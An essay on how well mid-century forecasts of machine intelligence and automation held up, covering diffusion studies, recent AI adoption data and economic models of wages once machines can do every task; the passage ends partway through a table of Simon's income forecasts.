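Herbert Simon made the boldest forecasts. In 1957 he predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. He also predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The date of that forecast is disputed, but Muehlhauser traced it to 1960, which puts its deadline at 1980. Writers often give 1965 because Simon (1965) reprinted the passage in *The shape of automation for men and management*.

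*Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) quotes another essay by Simon, from 1960. Simon said it would be surprising if computers did not match the brain's problem-solving within a decade, but he thought eyes, hands and legs would be much harder to replace. He also warned that a forecast of what machines could do "says nothing of how we shall use them", and he expected people to stay in work.

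Michael expected that within two decades, machines outside the laboratory would do "a credible job of original thinking", as good as that of most middle-level staff. I. J. Good, a British mathematician, guessed in 1962 that a machine capable of designing better machines would set off explosive growth in science in 1978.

Norbert Wiener's forecast of a factory without employees is harder to interpret, because he described both an engineering problem and a change in industry. Wiener (1948), in *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, thought only a lack of effort stood in the way and a programme on the scale of wartime radar would be enough. In a 1950 newspaper report that the blog Afflictor reprinted, he estimated 10 to 20 years for the new tools, or less than five if there was a war with Russia.

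| Forecast | Due | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957: a computer is world chess champion | 1967 | IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 | Right but late, by 30 years |
| Simon, 1960: machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 | In 2026 no robot can do the ordinary work of a plumber or a care assistant | Wrong |
| Michael, 1962: machines think as well as most middle-level staff | 1982 | Language models reached roughly this standard between 2023 and 2025 | Right but late, by about 40 years |
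| Good, 1962: a machine sets off explosive growth in science | 1978 | It had not happened by 1978, and in 1970 Good moved a similar forecast to about 1994 | Wrong |
| Wiener, 1950: automatic factories come into their own | 1970 | A few plants have run unattended since about 2000, but American manufacturers still employ over 12 million people | Right but late on capability, wrong on use |

In a 1994 interview, Simon said that all his predictions had come true except the one about chess, which was off by only a factor of four. He was right about the factor, since Deep Blue won forty years after he forecast a win within ten, but he judged the rest too generously. The examples he gave Creative Computing (1983) of what programs could then do included Caduceus, a medical program that a doctor might consult for a second opinion on a difficult case. That was impressive, but it fell far short of "any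 work a man can do."

Simon did get the order right, since software now does a great deal of mental work while robots struggle with an untidy room. The RAND panel expected household robots slightly before a machine that could score above 150 on an IQ test.

Michael's reasoning was weaker than his conclusion. He argued from the checkers program and the Perceptron, a machine that learned to recognise shapes. The Perceptron was a good example, because it is an ancestor of today's neural networks, but he could not have known how much more computing power such machines would need. The IBM 704, a leading scientific computer of the late 1950s, was about 2.9 million times slower than a 2015 smartphone. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1961 that a 704 with more memory might be as intelligent as a man in fairly broad areas, although he doubted it.

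Optimists like Simon and Good were not typical of their field. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. The last and largest group proved right when 2022 passed without such a computer.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, told a 1961 panel that pattern recognition and translation might require a new type of computer, in which no single component did a simple job that anyone could describe. That fairly describes the neural networks that eventually did both, although they run on digital chips. Shannon's remark is too vague to score because he set no date, but his reasoning has held up better than that of the forecasters who gave dates.

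Wiener's factory was late for a more practical reason. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) describes control systems that were designed to be fully automatic but fell short, so people stayed on to do whatever had proved infeasible to automate. In 1975, production engineers still expected complete plants to be fully automated soon, with a median forecast of 1985 in a survey reproduced in *A 1975 Technology Forecast* (Baudin, 2020). Since about 2001, Fanuc, a Japanese robot maker, has had a plant where robots build other robots for weeks without anyone present. But Fanuc makes a narrow range of products in a building designed around its machines, and few manufacturers are in that position.

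### From invention to common use

Frank Lynn studied 20 major innovations for the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress, which wanted to know how long an invention takes to affect the economy. He measured the average time from a discovery to the recognition that it could make money, and from then until it went on sale.

| Period | Discovery to recognised commercial potential | From there to first sale | Total |
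|---|---|---|---|
| 1885–1919 | 30 years | 7 years | 37 years |
| 1920–1944 | 16 years | 8 years | 24 years |
| 1945–1964 | 9 years | 5 years | 14 years |

These averages rest on about seven innovations for each period. The National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress also printed other breakdowns of the same 20 cases, which suggest a second explanation for the shorter times. Federally funded innovations took 19 years in total, compared with 31 for those funded by private industry, and consumer products took 20 years, compared with 34 for industrial ones. If government projects and consumer goods were more common after 1945, some of the speedup came from that change in the mix. Lynn's study, finished in 1965, also had to leave out any postwar discovery that had not yet reached the market, so if he sorted his cases by date of discovery, the slowest recent ones are missing.

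The economist Edwin Mansfield found less sign of acceleration. He studied 12 innovations in four industries, including the diesel locomotive, the continuous mining machine and the high-speed bottle filler. On average, about 14 years passed between invention and first use. It then took between 1 and 15 years for half the major firms in the industry to follow. Mansfield counted a firm as soon as it had introduced the machine on any scale, so the machine was not necessarily doing half the work by then. Steam and diesel locomotives shared the railways for at least thirty years.

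Mansfield also worked out why some machines spread faster than others. In his model, firms copy each other, so the ratio of users to non-users grows by a constant factor each year. The share of users therefore rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches 100%. In symbols, with *p* as the share of firms using the machine after *t* years:

p / (1 − p) = e^(a + bt)

The speed *b* is higher when the machine is more profitable and lower when it costs more relative to the size of the firm.

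The Commission concluded from the two studies that a major discovery might take 14 years to reach its first commercial use and perhaps another five to have a large effect on the economy. It based its forecast about the inventions that would matter by 1976 on this conclusion.

The Commission was right that the technologies that would matter to the economy by 1976 were already visible in 1966. Jet airliners, shipping containers, photocopiers, integrated circuits and industrial robots were all on the market by early 1966. The microprocessor appeared in 1971 and the first popular personal computer kit in 1975, but neither had much effect on the economy by 1976. The forecast was less useful than it sounds, though, because planners could not tell from it which of the visible inventions to prepare for. The supersonic airliner and the teaching machine, which the Commission's introduction gives as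 examples of technological change, came to very little.

The Commission's reasoning would have failed if someone had applied it in December 2016 to the decade ahead, because no language model was then in commercial development. Researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in June 2017. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by October 2025 about 800 million people were using it every week. The gap between paper and product was about five years, compared with 14 in Lynn's most recent group. Counting from the Perceptron of the late 1950s instead makes the gap more than sixty years, longer than any average in Lynn's table. Such measurements depend heavily on what the researcher counts as the discovery.

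### How fast AI is gaining ability

Early AI researchers saw success at checkers or chess as a first step towards general intelligence, but the next steps turned out to be far harder. Current tests are a better guide because they use paid work. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) collected 240 finished freelance projects in fields such as product design, architecture, animation and data analysis, which had taken professionals about 29 hours on average. They gave AI agents the same briefs and files, and people judged whether each result was at least as good as the professional's.

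In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Two slightly older models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%. Forecasters in the 1960s had no comparable record to cite.

The index still covers only part of a freelancer's job. It leaves out work that requires talking to clients or cooperating with a team, and each project came with a written description of what the customer wanted, so the agent did not have to find that out. If an agent succeeds on two projects in five, the customer also has to check its work to find out which ones succeeded.

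People who follow these results closely disagree about how long the rest will take. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but AI's progress in mathematics was a large part of what changed that view. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

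Patel's forecast can be scored in 2028 and again in 2030, if people can agree on what counts as matching the best expert in a field. No single outcome can prove Erdil's forecast wrong, because a 20% chance is consistent with the event happening or not happening. The two forecasts may be closer than their dates suggest, because Patel's dates are about ability, while full automation presumably also requires employers to hand over the work and someone to build the robots.

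Good's forecast dates moved later during the 1960s, while Patel's have moved earlier. Good was revising after disappointments and Patel after successes, which is some evidence that the field is in a different state now. It is weak evidence about whether 2030 is right, because a forecaster who reacts strongly to recent news can overshoot in either direction.

### How fast firms are using it

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they use AI to produce goods or services. The share that said yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to 9.7% in August 2025. Late in 2025 the Bureau changed the question to cover any business function, and the share rose to about 17%, so the figure depends heavily on the wording as well as on growth in AI use.

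On the older question, the ratio of users to non-users grew 2.8-fold in 23 months. If it kept growing at that pace, as in Mansfield's model, half of American firms would be using AI by about October 2029, seven years after ChatGPT appeared. That is in the middle of Mansfield's range of 1 to 15 years. The comparison slightly understates AI's relative speed, because Mansfield counted only major firms, which usually adopt new machines first, while most of the Bureau's firms are small. Even so, it doesn't support the idea that firms are adopting AI at an unprecedented speed.

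Workers have adopted AI faster than their employers. Gallup found at the end of 2025 that about a quarter of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a week, including 12% who used it every day. Scientists use it far more. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain and found that nearly half used AI every day.

Garrett's keypunch operators showed that using a tool is only the start. Programmers are the best test of what comes next, because they took up AI early and their output is easy to count. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm whose managers had ordered them to double their output with AI. Code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. But developers told to produce twice as many changes can make each one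 smaller, so the count alone does not prove that they did twice as much useful work.

MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but releases of finished software by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match.

A simple calculation shows how both figures can be true. Suppose that writing code takes up a share *s* of the work on a release, and that AI makes it 2.8 times as fast but leaves everything else as it was. The number of releases is then multiplied by:

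1 / (1 − s + s/2.8)

For this to equal 1.3, *s* has to be about 36%. The remaining 64% would be deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and getting approval. Even if AI wrote code instantly, releases would rise by only 56%. The real shares differ between firms, and 180% is the top of the measured range, but the calculation shows why a very large gain in one task can lead to only a modest gain in releases.

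The scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues met the same obstacle. They said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, but 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and only 25% said it had shrunk. Ideas had become easier to produce, but experiments still took as long as before.

### Which delays software removes

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's capability. They expect capability to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. Garrett made a similar point about organisational change in 1965, when he wrote that the real breakthrough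 with computers would come only after managers had rethought their firm's whole information system.

Software removes several of the delays that Lynn and Mansfield measured. A new AI model can reach customers within weeks of its training, whereas discoveries once took years to become products. A subscription costs little compared with a locomotive, and in Mansfield's model a smaller investment speeds up adoption. Firms also have no old machinery to wear out first, whereas railroads kept running steam engines beside diesels because the steam engines still worked.

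Much of the preparation that earlier machines required is also no longer needed. Langlois argues that engineers have usually found it cheaper to simplify a machine's surroundings than to build a machine that can handle them. Railway companies laid track across rough country because locomotives could not climb as people can, and offices in the 1960s converted their records to punched cards for computers to read. A language model can read the letters, spreadsheets and web pages that people already use, so a firm can start without converting its records.

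Other delays remain because somebody still has to check the work, take responsibility for mistakes, get approval and persuade customers that they want more of the product. The coding studies measure these delays, which have not shrunk much. People who expect AI to spread in a few years and people who expect it to take decades disagree mainly about whether they will. If AI learns to review and test code reliably, the 64% in the calculation above will start to fall, and output could rise sharply without any new gain in coding. Firms would also have to trust the review, which usually requires a record of results, and an AI system replaced every few months has little time to build one.

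Nearly all the old delays still apply to physical work. A robot that could do a plumber's job would need factories to build it, customers willing to pay for it and mechanics to repair it, and it would have to work in houses that nobody designed for robots. Machines still lack the eyes, hands and legs that Simon wrote about, and Mansfield's 1 to 15 years would begin only when the first firm put such a robot to work.

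## Whether people keep working when machines can do everything

If engineers give machines the eyes, hands and legs that Simon thought so hard to copy, machines may come to outdo people at every task. Simon did not think this would put people out of work. He argued in 1960, and again in a 1965 book, that an employer can gain by hiring someone who is worse than a machine at everything, as long as there are too few machines to do all the work. Economists call this principle comparative advantage, and the English economist David Ricardo used it two centuries ago to explain trade between countries.

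### Hiring someone a machine can beat

Imagine a firm with a few machines, some letters to write, and more invoices to check than the machines have time for.

| | Person, per hour | Machine, per hour | Machine's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices checked | 10 | 1,000 | 100 times |
| Letters written | 4 | 40 | 10 times |

Suppose a machine checks 1,000 invoices an hour and each is worth 20 cents to the firm, so an hour of machine time is worth $200. The machine can write four letters in six minutes, but in that time it could have checked $20 worth of invoices. A person can write the same four letters in an hour. The firm therefore gains by hiring anyone who will write them for less than $20, even though the machine is ten times as fast. A person who checked invoices instead would save the firm only $2 an hour, because the machine is 100 times as fast at that task. In general, the most a firm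 will pay a person for an hour's work is what an hour of machine time is worth, divided by how many times faster the machine is at the task where its advantage is smallest.

The $200 depends on machines being scarce. As firms buy more of them, the backlog of invoices disappears, and competing suppliers push the price of machine time down towards the cost of building and running a machine.

| Price of an hour of machine time | Most a firm will pay a person per hour |
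|---|---|
| $200 | $20 |
| $80 | $8 |
| $50 | $5 |
| $10 | $1 |

A full-time worker paid $8 an hour earns about $16,000 a year, roughly the official poverty line for one American living alone. Once machine time costs less than $80 an hour, people can still find work but can't live on the pay. A minimum wage would replace that low pay with unemployment. At the federal minimum of $7.25, no firm would hire a letter writer once machine time cost less than $72.50.

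Cheap machines also make goods cheaper. Workers whose pay falls from $20 to $1 are no worse off if everything they buy costs a twentieth of what it did. The price of letters and other things that machines can make in any quantity might well fall that far. Rents would not, because machines can't make more land, and the price of electricity would not if data centres were bidding for the same supply as homes. So how well people could live on such pay depends on how much of their spending goes on things that machines can't make plentiful.

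### Simon's result on wages

Simon called himself a technical radical and an economic conservative, according to Gray (1970), a review of his book in a student newspaper. He forecast that machines would be able to do every job in an organisation well before 1985, but he believed the economy would absorb them as it had absorbed earlier machines.

Simon's 1960 essay, "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?", gives an example of comparative advantage, which Langlois quotes. If computers were a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation, businesses would employ fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers. Executives would similarly leave investment decisions to computers and spend their time on employees' grievances. Simon made up the speeds, and employment in the two office jobs moved in the opposite direction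 from his example. The number of bookkeepers kept growing through the 1970s, while the number of stenographers fell, partly because managers could talk into a dictating machine. His principle may still be sound, but it is hard to predict which tasks will give machines the smallest advantage over people.

The 1965 book, *The Shape of Automation*, adds an argument about pay. The economist Joshua Gans reconstructs it on his blog, Digitopoly. Simon imagined an economy that produces a single good, which people can either consume or save as capital. Labour is the only thing in fixed supply. Making one unit of the good takes *a* units of labour and *b* units of capital. A firm that uses a unit of capital has to replace it and pay interest at rate *r*, so capital costs 1 + *r*. Competition makes the price of the good, which is 1, equal to its cost:

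w × a + (1 + r) × b = 1

If *a* and *b* are both 0.5 and the interest rate is 10%, the wage *w* is 0.90. If a new method halves the labour and needs the same capital, the wage doubles to 1.80. If a new method instead cuts the capital to 0.4 and needs the same labour, the wage rises to 1.12. Workers get the whole gain in both cases because the interest rate stays at 10%. Simon assumed that people's willingness to save keeps it there, because if the rate rose, they would save more until it came down again.

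He allowed one exception, a method that saves labour but uses so much more capital that capital becomes scarce and interest rises sharply. For example, a method might need only 0.1 units of labour but 0.75 of capital. At 10% interest, the wage would rise to 1.75. But if there is too little capital for every firm to switch, some firms keep using the old method, interest rises to 23%, and the wage falls to 0.77.

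Francesco Caselli and Alan Manning published a more general version of Simon's result in 2019, without knowing about his. They found that average wages rise if investment goods become cheaper relative to consumer goods, as they have in the past. In a comment under Gans's post, the economist Ben Moll wrote that he, Lukasz Rachel and Pascual Restrepo could overturn the result by assuming that the supply of capital responds less than perfectly to a higher return. Under that assumption, the exception Simon considered rare could be common.

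The equation also fails to hold steady once a process needs no labour, which Simon's own technical forecast implied. Suppose such a process needs 0.8 units of capital. At 10% interest it costs 0.88 to make something that sells for 1, so firms keep borrowing until interest reaches 25%. At that rate, firms using the old method can pay a wage of only 0.75. If engineers reduce the capital the automatic process needs to 0.5, the wage falls to zero, unless they have also improved the method that people use. People with savings would gain a lot from the higher interest. Simon's proof therefore holds as long as a fully automatic process costs too much to be worth using, and after that the interest rate cannot stay constant.

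### The workforce he expected in 1985

Simon thought that people kept their largest advantage in flexible problem-solving, in flexible use of the senses and hands, and in walking to wherever these were needed. He used this to predict the jobs of 1985. Some people would do small tasks that needed hand and eye or were not worth automating. Others would maintain the machines, handle unplanned events as managers, design products and organisations, or provide personal services. He expected people to move from the first kinds of work towards design, management and services, and added that "perhaps more of us will be salesmen".

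Langlois judged in 2002 that these predictions had held up remarkably well and that Simon had clearly foreseen the service economy. Simon was right about the direction, since most of the jobs added between 1960 and 1985 were in services. But Langlois reports no proportions, and nearly any job fits somewhere on the list, though office clerks fit least well.

The cause is also uncertain. Course notes on MIT OpenCourseWare attribute the move to services to slower productivity growth in that sector and to people spending more on services as they get richer. Both would have shifted jobs in the same direction even without computers.

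Langlois went further than Simon. He argued that simplifying a machine's surroundings was cheaper than making it adaptable, so machines would stay narrow and people would specialise in judgment and ambiguous situations. That was a fair summary of machines in 2002. Companies have since found it worthwhile to train one large language model that can check invoices, write letters and answer complaints. Comparative advantage still applies to such a model, since it depends only on relative speed, but it is no longer obvious that people's advantage lies in judgment.

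Simon correctly forecast that work would not run out. About 66 million Americans had jobs in 1960 and 107 million in 1985, a rise from 56% of adults to 60%. He was less clearly right about full employment, since the unemployment rate was 7.2% in 1985, though much of that was left over from the recession of 1981–82. His most interesting claim was that people would stay in work alongside machines that could do anything a person could. We can't test that claim against 1985 because no such machines existed. People who cite Simon to show that advanced AI is harmless to jobs are relying on an argument that the employment record since 1960 can't confirm.

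### Heilbroner on appetite

In a March 1966 review of Simon's book, Robert Heilbroner expected machines to take over more and more tasks, and he doubted that people would want everything the machines could make. He calculated that Simon's forecast of 3% growth would give the average family $112,000 a year in 2045. By then "or a great deal sooner", as The Wilson Quarterly quotes him, people would tacitly have limited how much they bought. If spending stopped growing while productivity kept rising, jobs would disappear.

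Simon replied in The New York Review of Books in May. He wrote that he had great respect for people's ability to find reasonable ways to spend $112,000 "without vomiting". He thought the world's economic problems would be problems of scarcity for at least the next generation. He pointed out that unemployment was below 4% after half a century of rapid technical progress, and concluded that economic institutions, not technology, determine how many people have jobs.

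*The Automation Bogy*, published in *Dissent*, teased Ben Seligman and other pessimists for predicting a future in which people had to choose between overeating and boredom, even though the jobless would have no money for food. The joke makes a fair point, because the same person can't have both too many goods and too little income. But some people can have too much while others have too little, which was the Triple Revolution committee's complaint.

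Simon has been right so far that people's wants would not reach a ceiling. American households saved about a tenth of their after-tax income in the mid-1960s and about a twentieth in 2024, although they were much richer by then. Buyers did get enough of particular goods, as Bessen found for textiles and steel, but they spent the money on other things. Even if wants did reach a ceiling, people could share the remaining work by working shorter hours.

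Simon's evidence about unemployment supports his argument less well. The machines of 1916 to 1966 needed operators, so those fifty years can't show what happens when machines need none. Even if people always wanted more, they could still have no jobs if machines supplied everything they wanted for less than it costs to keep a worker alive.

### Leontief on horses

Many working horses lost their jobs to machines. The Geography of Transport Systems' *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900* quotes the historian Gregory Clark, who writes that England had 3.25 million working horses in 1901, long after steam engines had taken over the railways and factories. By 1924, after the arrival of the petrol engine, there were fewer than two million. Clark adds that there was always some wage at which all the horses could have kept their jobs, but it was too low to pay for their feed.

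In a 1983 chapter reprinted by the blog Fabius Maximus (2015), Wassily Leontief disputed economists' promise that displaced workers would always find something else to do. He wrote that this was no truer of people than of horses. Lower wages could delay the replacement of workers, as smaller rations of oats could have delayed the replacement of horses by tractors, but only for a time, because tractors could improve without any obvious limit while a horse needed a certain amount to eat.

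Leontief (1979), in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, also used horses to show that productivity can be misleading. If a farm brings in the same harvest with fewer horses each year, output per horse keeps rising until the last horse leaves, even though the horses are losing value. In the same way, a rise in output per worker is not enough to show that workers have become more valuable.

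According to Gans, Simon argued that horses disappeared because people breed them to sell, so owners bred fewer when demand fell, whereas the number of people does not depend on what employers will pay. This explains well why horses disappeared, but it is less reassuring for workers than it seems. A fixed supply of labour lets workers collect the gains from progress only if production still needs labour. If it doesn't, the workers are still there, but employers have no use for their labour.

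A better reply to Leontief is that horses could do only a few jobs, mainly pulling and carrying, and engines could do all of them. People can do thousands of tasks, so when machines took over some, other work was left. This reply holds for every machine so far, but it fails if machines can do every task. Economists have recently tried to work out what would happen to wages in that case.

### Models of full automation

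*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) treats all work as a set of tasks that vary in complexity. Machines do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises over time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do every task a person can. The tasks complement one another, so doing much more of one only partly makes up for a shortage of another.

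Their basic model is simple enough to work through with invented numbers. Suppose each worker has *K* units of machinery, and one unit of machinery does as much as one worker at any task it can do. If machines can do a share *m* of the tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, then

output per worker = 1 / (m²/K + (1 − m)²)

and the wage is the square of output × (1 − m). Both formulas hold until *m* reaches K / (K + 1). With four units of machinery per worker, that is 80%.

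| Share of tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 40% | 2.5 | 2.3 | 90% |
| 60% | 4.0 | 2.6 | 64% |
| 70% | 4.7 | 2.0 | 42% |
| 80% or more | 5.0 | 1.0 | 20% |

Wages rise at first because machines produce so much that the tasks only people can do become the scarce part of the product. Later, workers crowd into fewer and fewer tasks, and their labor becomes less scarce. Once 80% of tasks are automated, workers are no scarcer than machines, so an employer values an extra person and an extra unit of machinery equally, even though the remaining tasks still need people.

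More machinery postpones the collapse in wages. If machinery per worker rises from four units to nine, the wage at 80% automation is 3.2 instead of 1.0, and the collapse comes at 90%. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. Once machines can do all the tasks, the wage is 1.0 however much machinery there is.

In their simulations, output grew about ten times faster than on the usual path whether full automation took 20 years or five, and wages collapsed near the end. In another simulation, AI quickly took over a large block of tasks but left a long tail of harder ones. Wages collapsed there too, then recovered once enough machinery had been built to make labour scarce again.

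Restrepo (2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion in *We Won't be Missed*, where total wages after AGI are at least as high as before it. Restrepo argues that some workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce as they used to. If a competitive economy gains nothing by letting them do so, they must already earn at least as much where they are.

The two models agree more than this suggests. Restrepo's "before" is an economy that uses no computing, which corresponds to the first row of the table, where the wage is the same as in the last row. Korinek and Suh measure the collapse from the peak in between. A worker in an economy with 60% automation would lose about 60% of their pay by the end, yet still earn what a worker did before automation began. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) similarly object in *Discussion* that it is unclear whether workers would gain by moving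 from today's partial automation to full automation. Comparing against partial automation is more useful for people who have jobs now.

Even the floor under wages holds only if a zone without AGI could get the land, energy and minerals it needs, and the rest of the economy would be bidding for them too. Restrepo accepts that the proof fails if the zone could not get them, but expects AGI to increase the supply of these resources. Thompson and colleagues are less confident and name rare earth minerals as a possible limit.

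### Why comparative advantage does not protect pay

Restrepo shows that if computing power keeps growing, the economy eventually automates all "bottleneck" work, meaning essential work that would hold back the whole economy if only people did it. Output of everything else would grow while output of that work stayed fixed, so it would become worth spending computing power on it, even if machines were relatively bad at it. Comparative advantage seems to imply that machines and people will each specialise in what they do relatively best, but for bottleneck work this breaks down as computing power grows.

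As in the example of the letters, people across the economy could still earn a wage equal to the value of the computing power they save by doing the work themselves. Wages would stop rising with economic growth, and labour's share of income would fall towards zero as computing expands.

Restrepo's figures give a rough idea of how far off this is. A human brain performs an estimated 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, and all the world's computers together perform about 10²¹. At the middle estimate, the brains of some 3.6 billion workers perform about 360,000 times as many operations as the computers, so computing power would have to double about 18 times to match them. This comparison probably overstates the value of human work, because a machine needn't copy a whole brain to do a job, and a cheap chip already does arithmetic far better than a person.

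Machine time may also stay expensive for longer than the models assume. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of jobs that computer vision could already do, which found that people would remain cheaper for decades even if the technology's cost halved every year.

For now, workers' share of income can shrink without their pay falling. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) estimated that the falling labour share accounted for 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019. They found that further automation should raise wages in all twelve rich countries they studied, which would put those countries in the upper rows of the table. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) has a similar result for AI that substitutes imperfectly for labour. If AI substitutes perfectly, wages fall while output per worker keeps rising, as output per horse did.

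### A few tasks left to people

Machines may take over whole jobs much later than they take over individual tasks. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) assumes that a job needs a person as long as machines can't do at least one of its core tasks. If machines can do a share β of all tasks, and each job's tasks are drawn at random, the probability that they can do all of a job's ten core tasks is β¹⁰. When machines can do 90% of tasks, only 35% of such jobs are gone. At 99%, 90% are gone. Employment would therefore look fairly safe for a long time and then fall fast. The random draw is an optimistic assumption, because a machine that can do one of a clerk's tasks can probably do the others, in which case jobs would start to disappear earlier.

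A worker who is still good at something also needs an employer who can use that skill. In an example from *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), people keep an advantage in skill, but AI systems become better at coordinating with one another. Small firms run by people survive at first. Once AI firms can grow very large, adding people slows them down, and they undercut the firms run by people. The workers at those firms are left with whatever they could get without a job. In the same way, if managing the letter writer costs a firm $5 an hour, the firm gains nothing by hiring that person when machine time costs $50 an hour.

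Korinek and Suh find that wages can keep growing if society keeps enough "nostalgic jobs", their term for jobs reserved for people although machines could do them, such as those of priests, judges and lawmakers. In the worked model, reserving 30% of tasks for people stops automation at 70%, where the wage is 2.0. If machinery per worker then rises from four units to nine, the wage more than doubles, to 4.3, because people stay scarce while everything else gets cheaper.

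Restrepo also expects some work to stay with people, including hospitality, live performance and crafts, but finds that it can't provide rising wages. Fortune (2026) summarized his argument as "most work isn't important enough to replace." In his model, firms leave such work alone because plenty of people already do it cheaply. If pay rose above the cost of the computing power needed, firms would automate it.

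The two results differ because Korinek and Suh assume that machines may not do the reserved tasks and that the economy can't do without those tasks. Restrepo assumes that enough computing power can make up for any missing human touch, and asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a superhuman AI doctor because it wasn't human. Thompson and colleagues counter that sports spectators pay to see people struggle and succeed, so no amount of computing could replace an athlete. The United States still has more than six million horses, mostly for riding, racing and showing, because customers want the horse itself. Few customers have shown a similar preference for human workers in tasks such as checking invoices.

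Even if customers strongly prefer human workers, that preference may support only some workers. In a version of Korinek and Suh's model where workers differ in skill, a shrinking group of superstars earns ever more while automation devalues most of the labour force. Few people work as judges or professional athletes, but many more work in personal care and teaching, so wages would depend heavily on whether customers insisted on human carers and teachers and could afford them.

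Where pay collapses, people would need another source of income. Output is higher in all these models, but most of it goes to the owners of machines and computing power. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing out the returns. Leontief said in 1979 that "human beings are not horses; they can reason", and that in a democracy they can vote. He joked in 1983 that if horses had joined a political party, Congress would have paid to put all 20 million of them out to pasture. Thompson and colleagues are less sure that votes would be enough, because the shareholders of AI companies could turn their wealth into overwhelming political power.

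## Productivity, incomes and hours: the forecasts of abundance and leisure

If machines replace workers on a large scale, output per hour has to grow faster, whether or not the workers find new jobs. A country that makes the same goods with 10% fewer hours of work has raised its output per hour by 11%. If the displaced workers move to other jobs, the country produces more with the same hours, so output per hour also rises. Unemployment may never reflect such a change, and wages may take years to reflect it, so anyone who says that an automation revolution has begun should first be able to point to faster productivity growth. Slow productivity growth is stronger evidence against such a revolution than fast growth is for one, because better schooling or a recovery from a recession can also speed up growth.

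### Growth in output per hour

The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution wrote that output per hour had risen by more than 3.5% a year in 1961, 1962 and 1963, and that 1960 marked "the first visible upsurge" of cybernation. It expected productivity growth to speed up, and noted that a durable machine could already cost as little as a third of the yearly wages of the worker it replaced.

Those three years were a poor sample, because they came just after a recession, when output per hour usually grows quickly.

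The National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress used a longer period. Output per hour in the private economy had grown by 3.2% a year from 1947 to 1965, compared with 2% a year in the 35 years before the end of the war. The Commission's three union presidents stressed that growth had sped up by more than half. Outside farming, however, it had risen only from 2% to 2.5%. Farming, including the movement of workers off the land, therefore accounted for more than half of the acceleration, and it could not continue to do so for long with only 4.8 million people left on farms.

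The Commission forecast growth not much faster than 2.8% a year. The forecast was below 3.2% because it covered the whole economy, including government employees. The Commission thought that growth might speed up moderately in the longer run.

These are the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures for businesses other than farms.

| Period | Growth in output per hour (a year) |
|---|---|
| 1947–1973 | 2.8% |
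| 1973–1979 | 1.2% |
| 1979–1990 | 1.5% |
| 1990–2000 | 2.2% |
| 2000–2007 | 2.7% |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5% |

The Ad Hoc Committee was wrong, because productivity growth averaged only about 2% a year over the following decade. The Commission was right that growth would not speed up sharply, but it did not foresee the slowdown that began in 1973. Output per hour was a little over three times as high in 2025 as in 1965. If it had grown 3.2% a year, it would have been more than six times as high.

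Economists still disagree about why growth slowed. They have blamed the oil price rise of 1973, a shortage of inventions as useful as electricity and the car, and the shift of workers into services, where output per hour is harder to raise.

### Simon's family incomes

Herbert Simon's income forecasts can be checked more exactly because he gave amounts and dates. In his 1966 letter to The New York Review of Books, which answered Heilbroner's worry that people would run out of things to buy, he put average income at $14,000 in 1986 and $28,000 in 2006. Income would double every 20 years, or grow 3.5% a year, from about $7,000 in the mid-1960s, which was close to the median family's income at the time.

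Simon meant mid-1960s dollars. The consumer price index was 32.4 in 1966, 109.6 in 1986 and 201.6 in 2006, so $14,000 in 1966 was worth about $47,400 in 1986 (14,000 × 109.6 / 32.4).

| | 1986 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Simon's forecast, in 1966 dollars | $14,000 | $28,000 |
| Forecast in that year's dollars | $47,400 | $174,200 |
| Actual average family income | $34,900 | $77,300 |
| Actual median family income | $29,500 | $58,400 |

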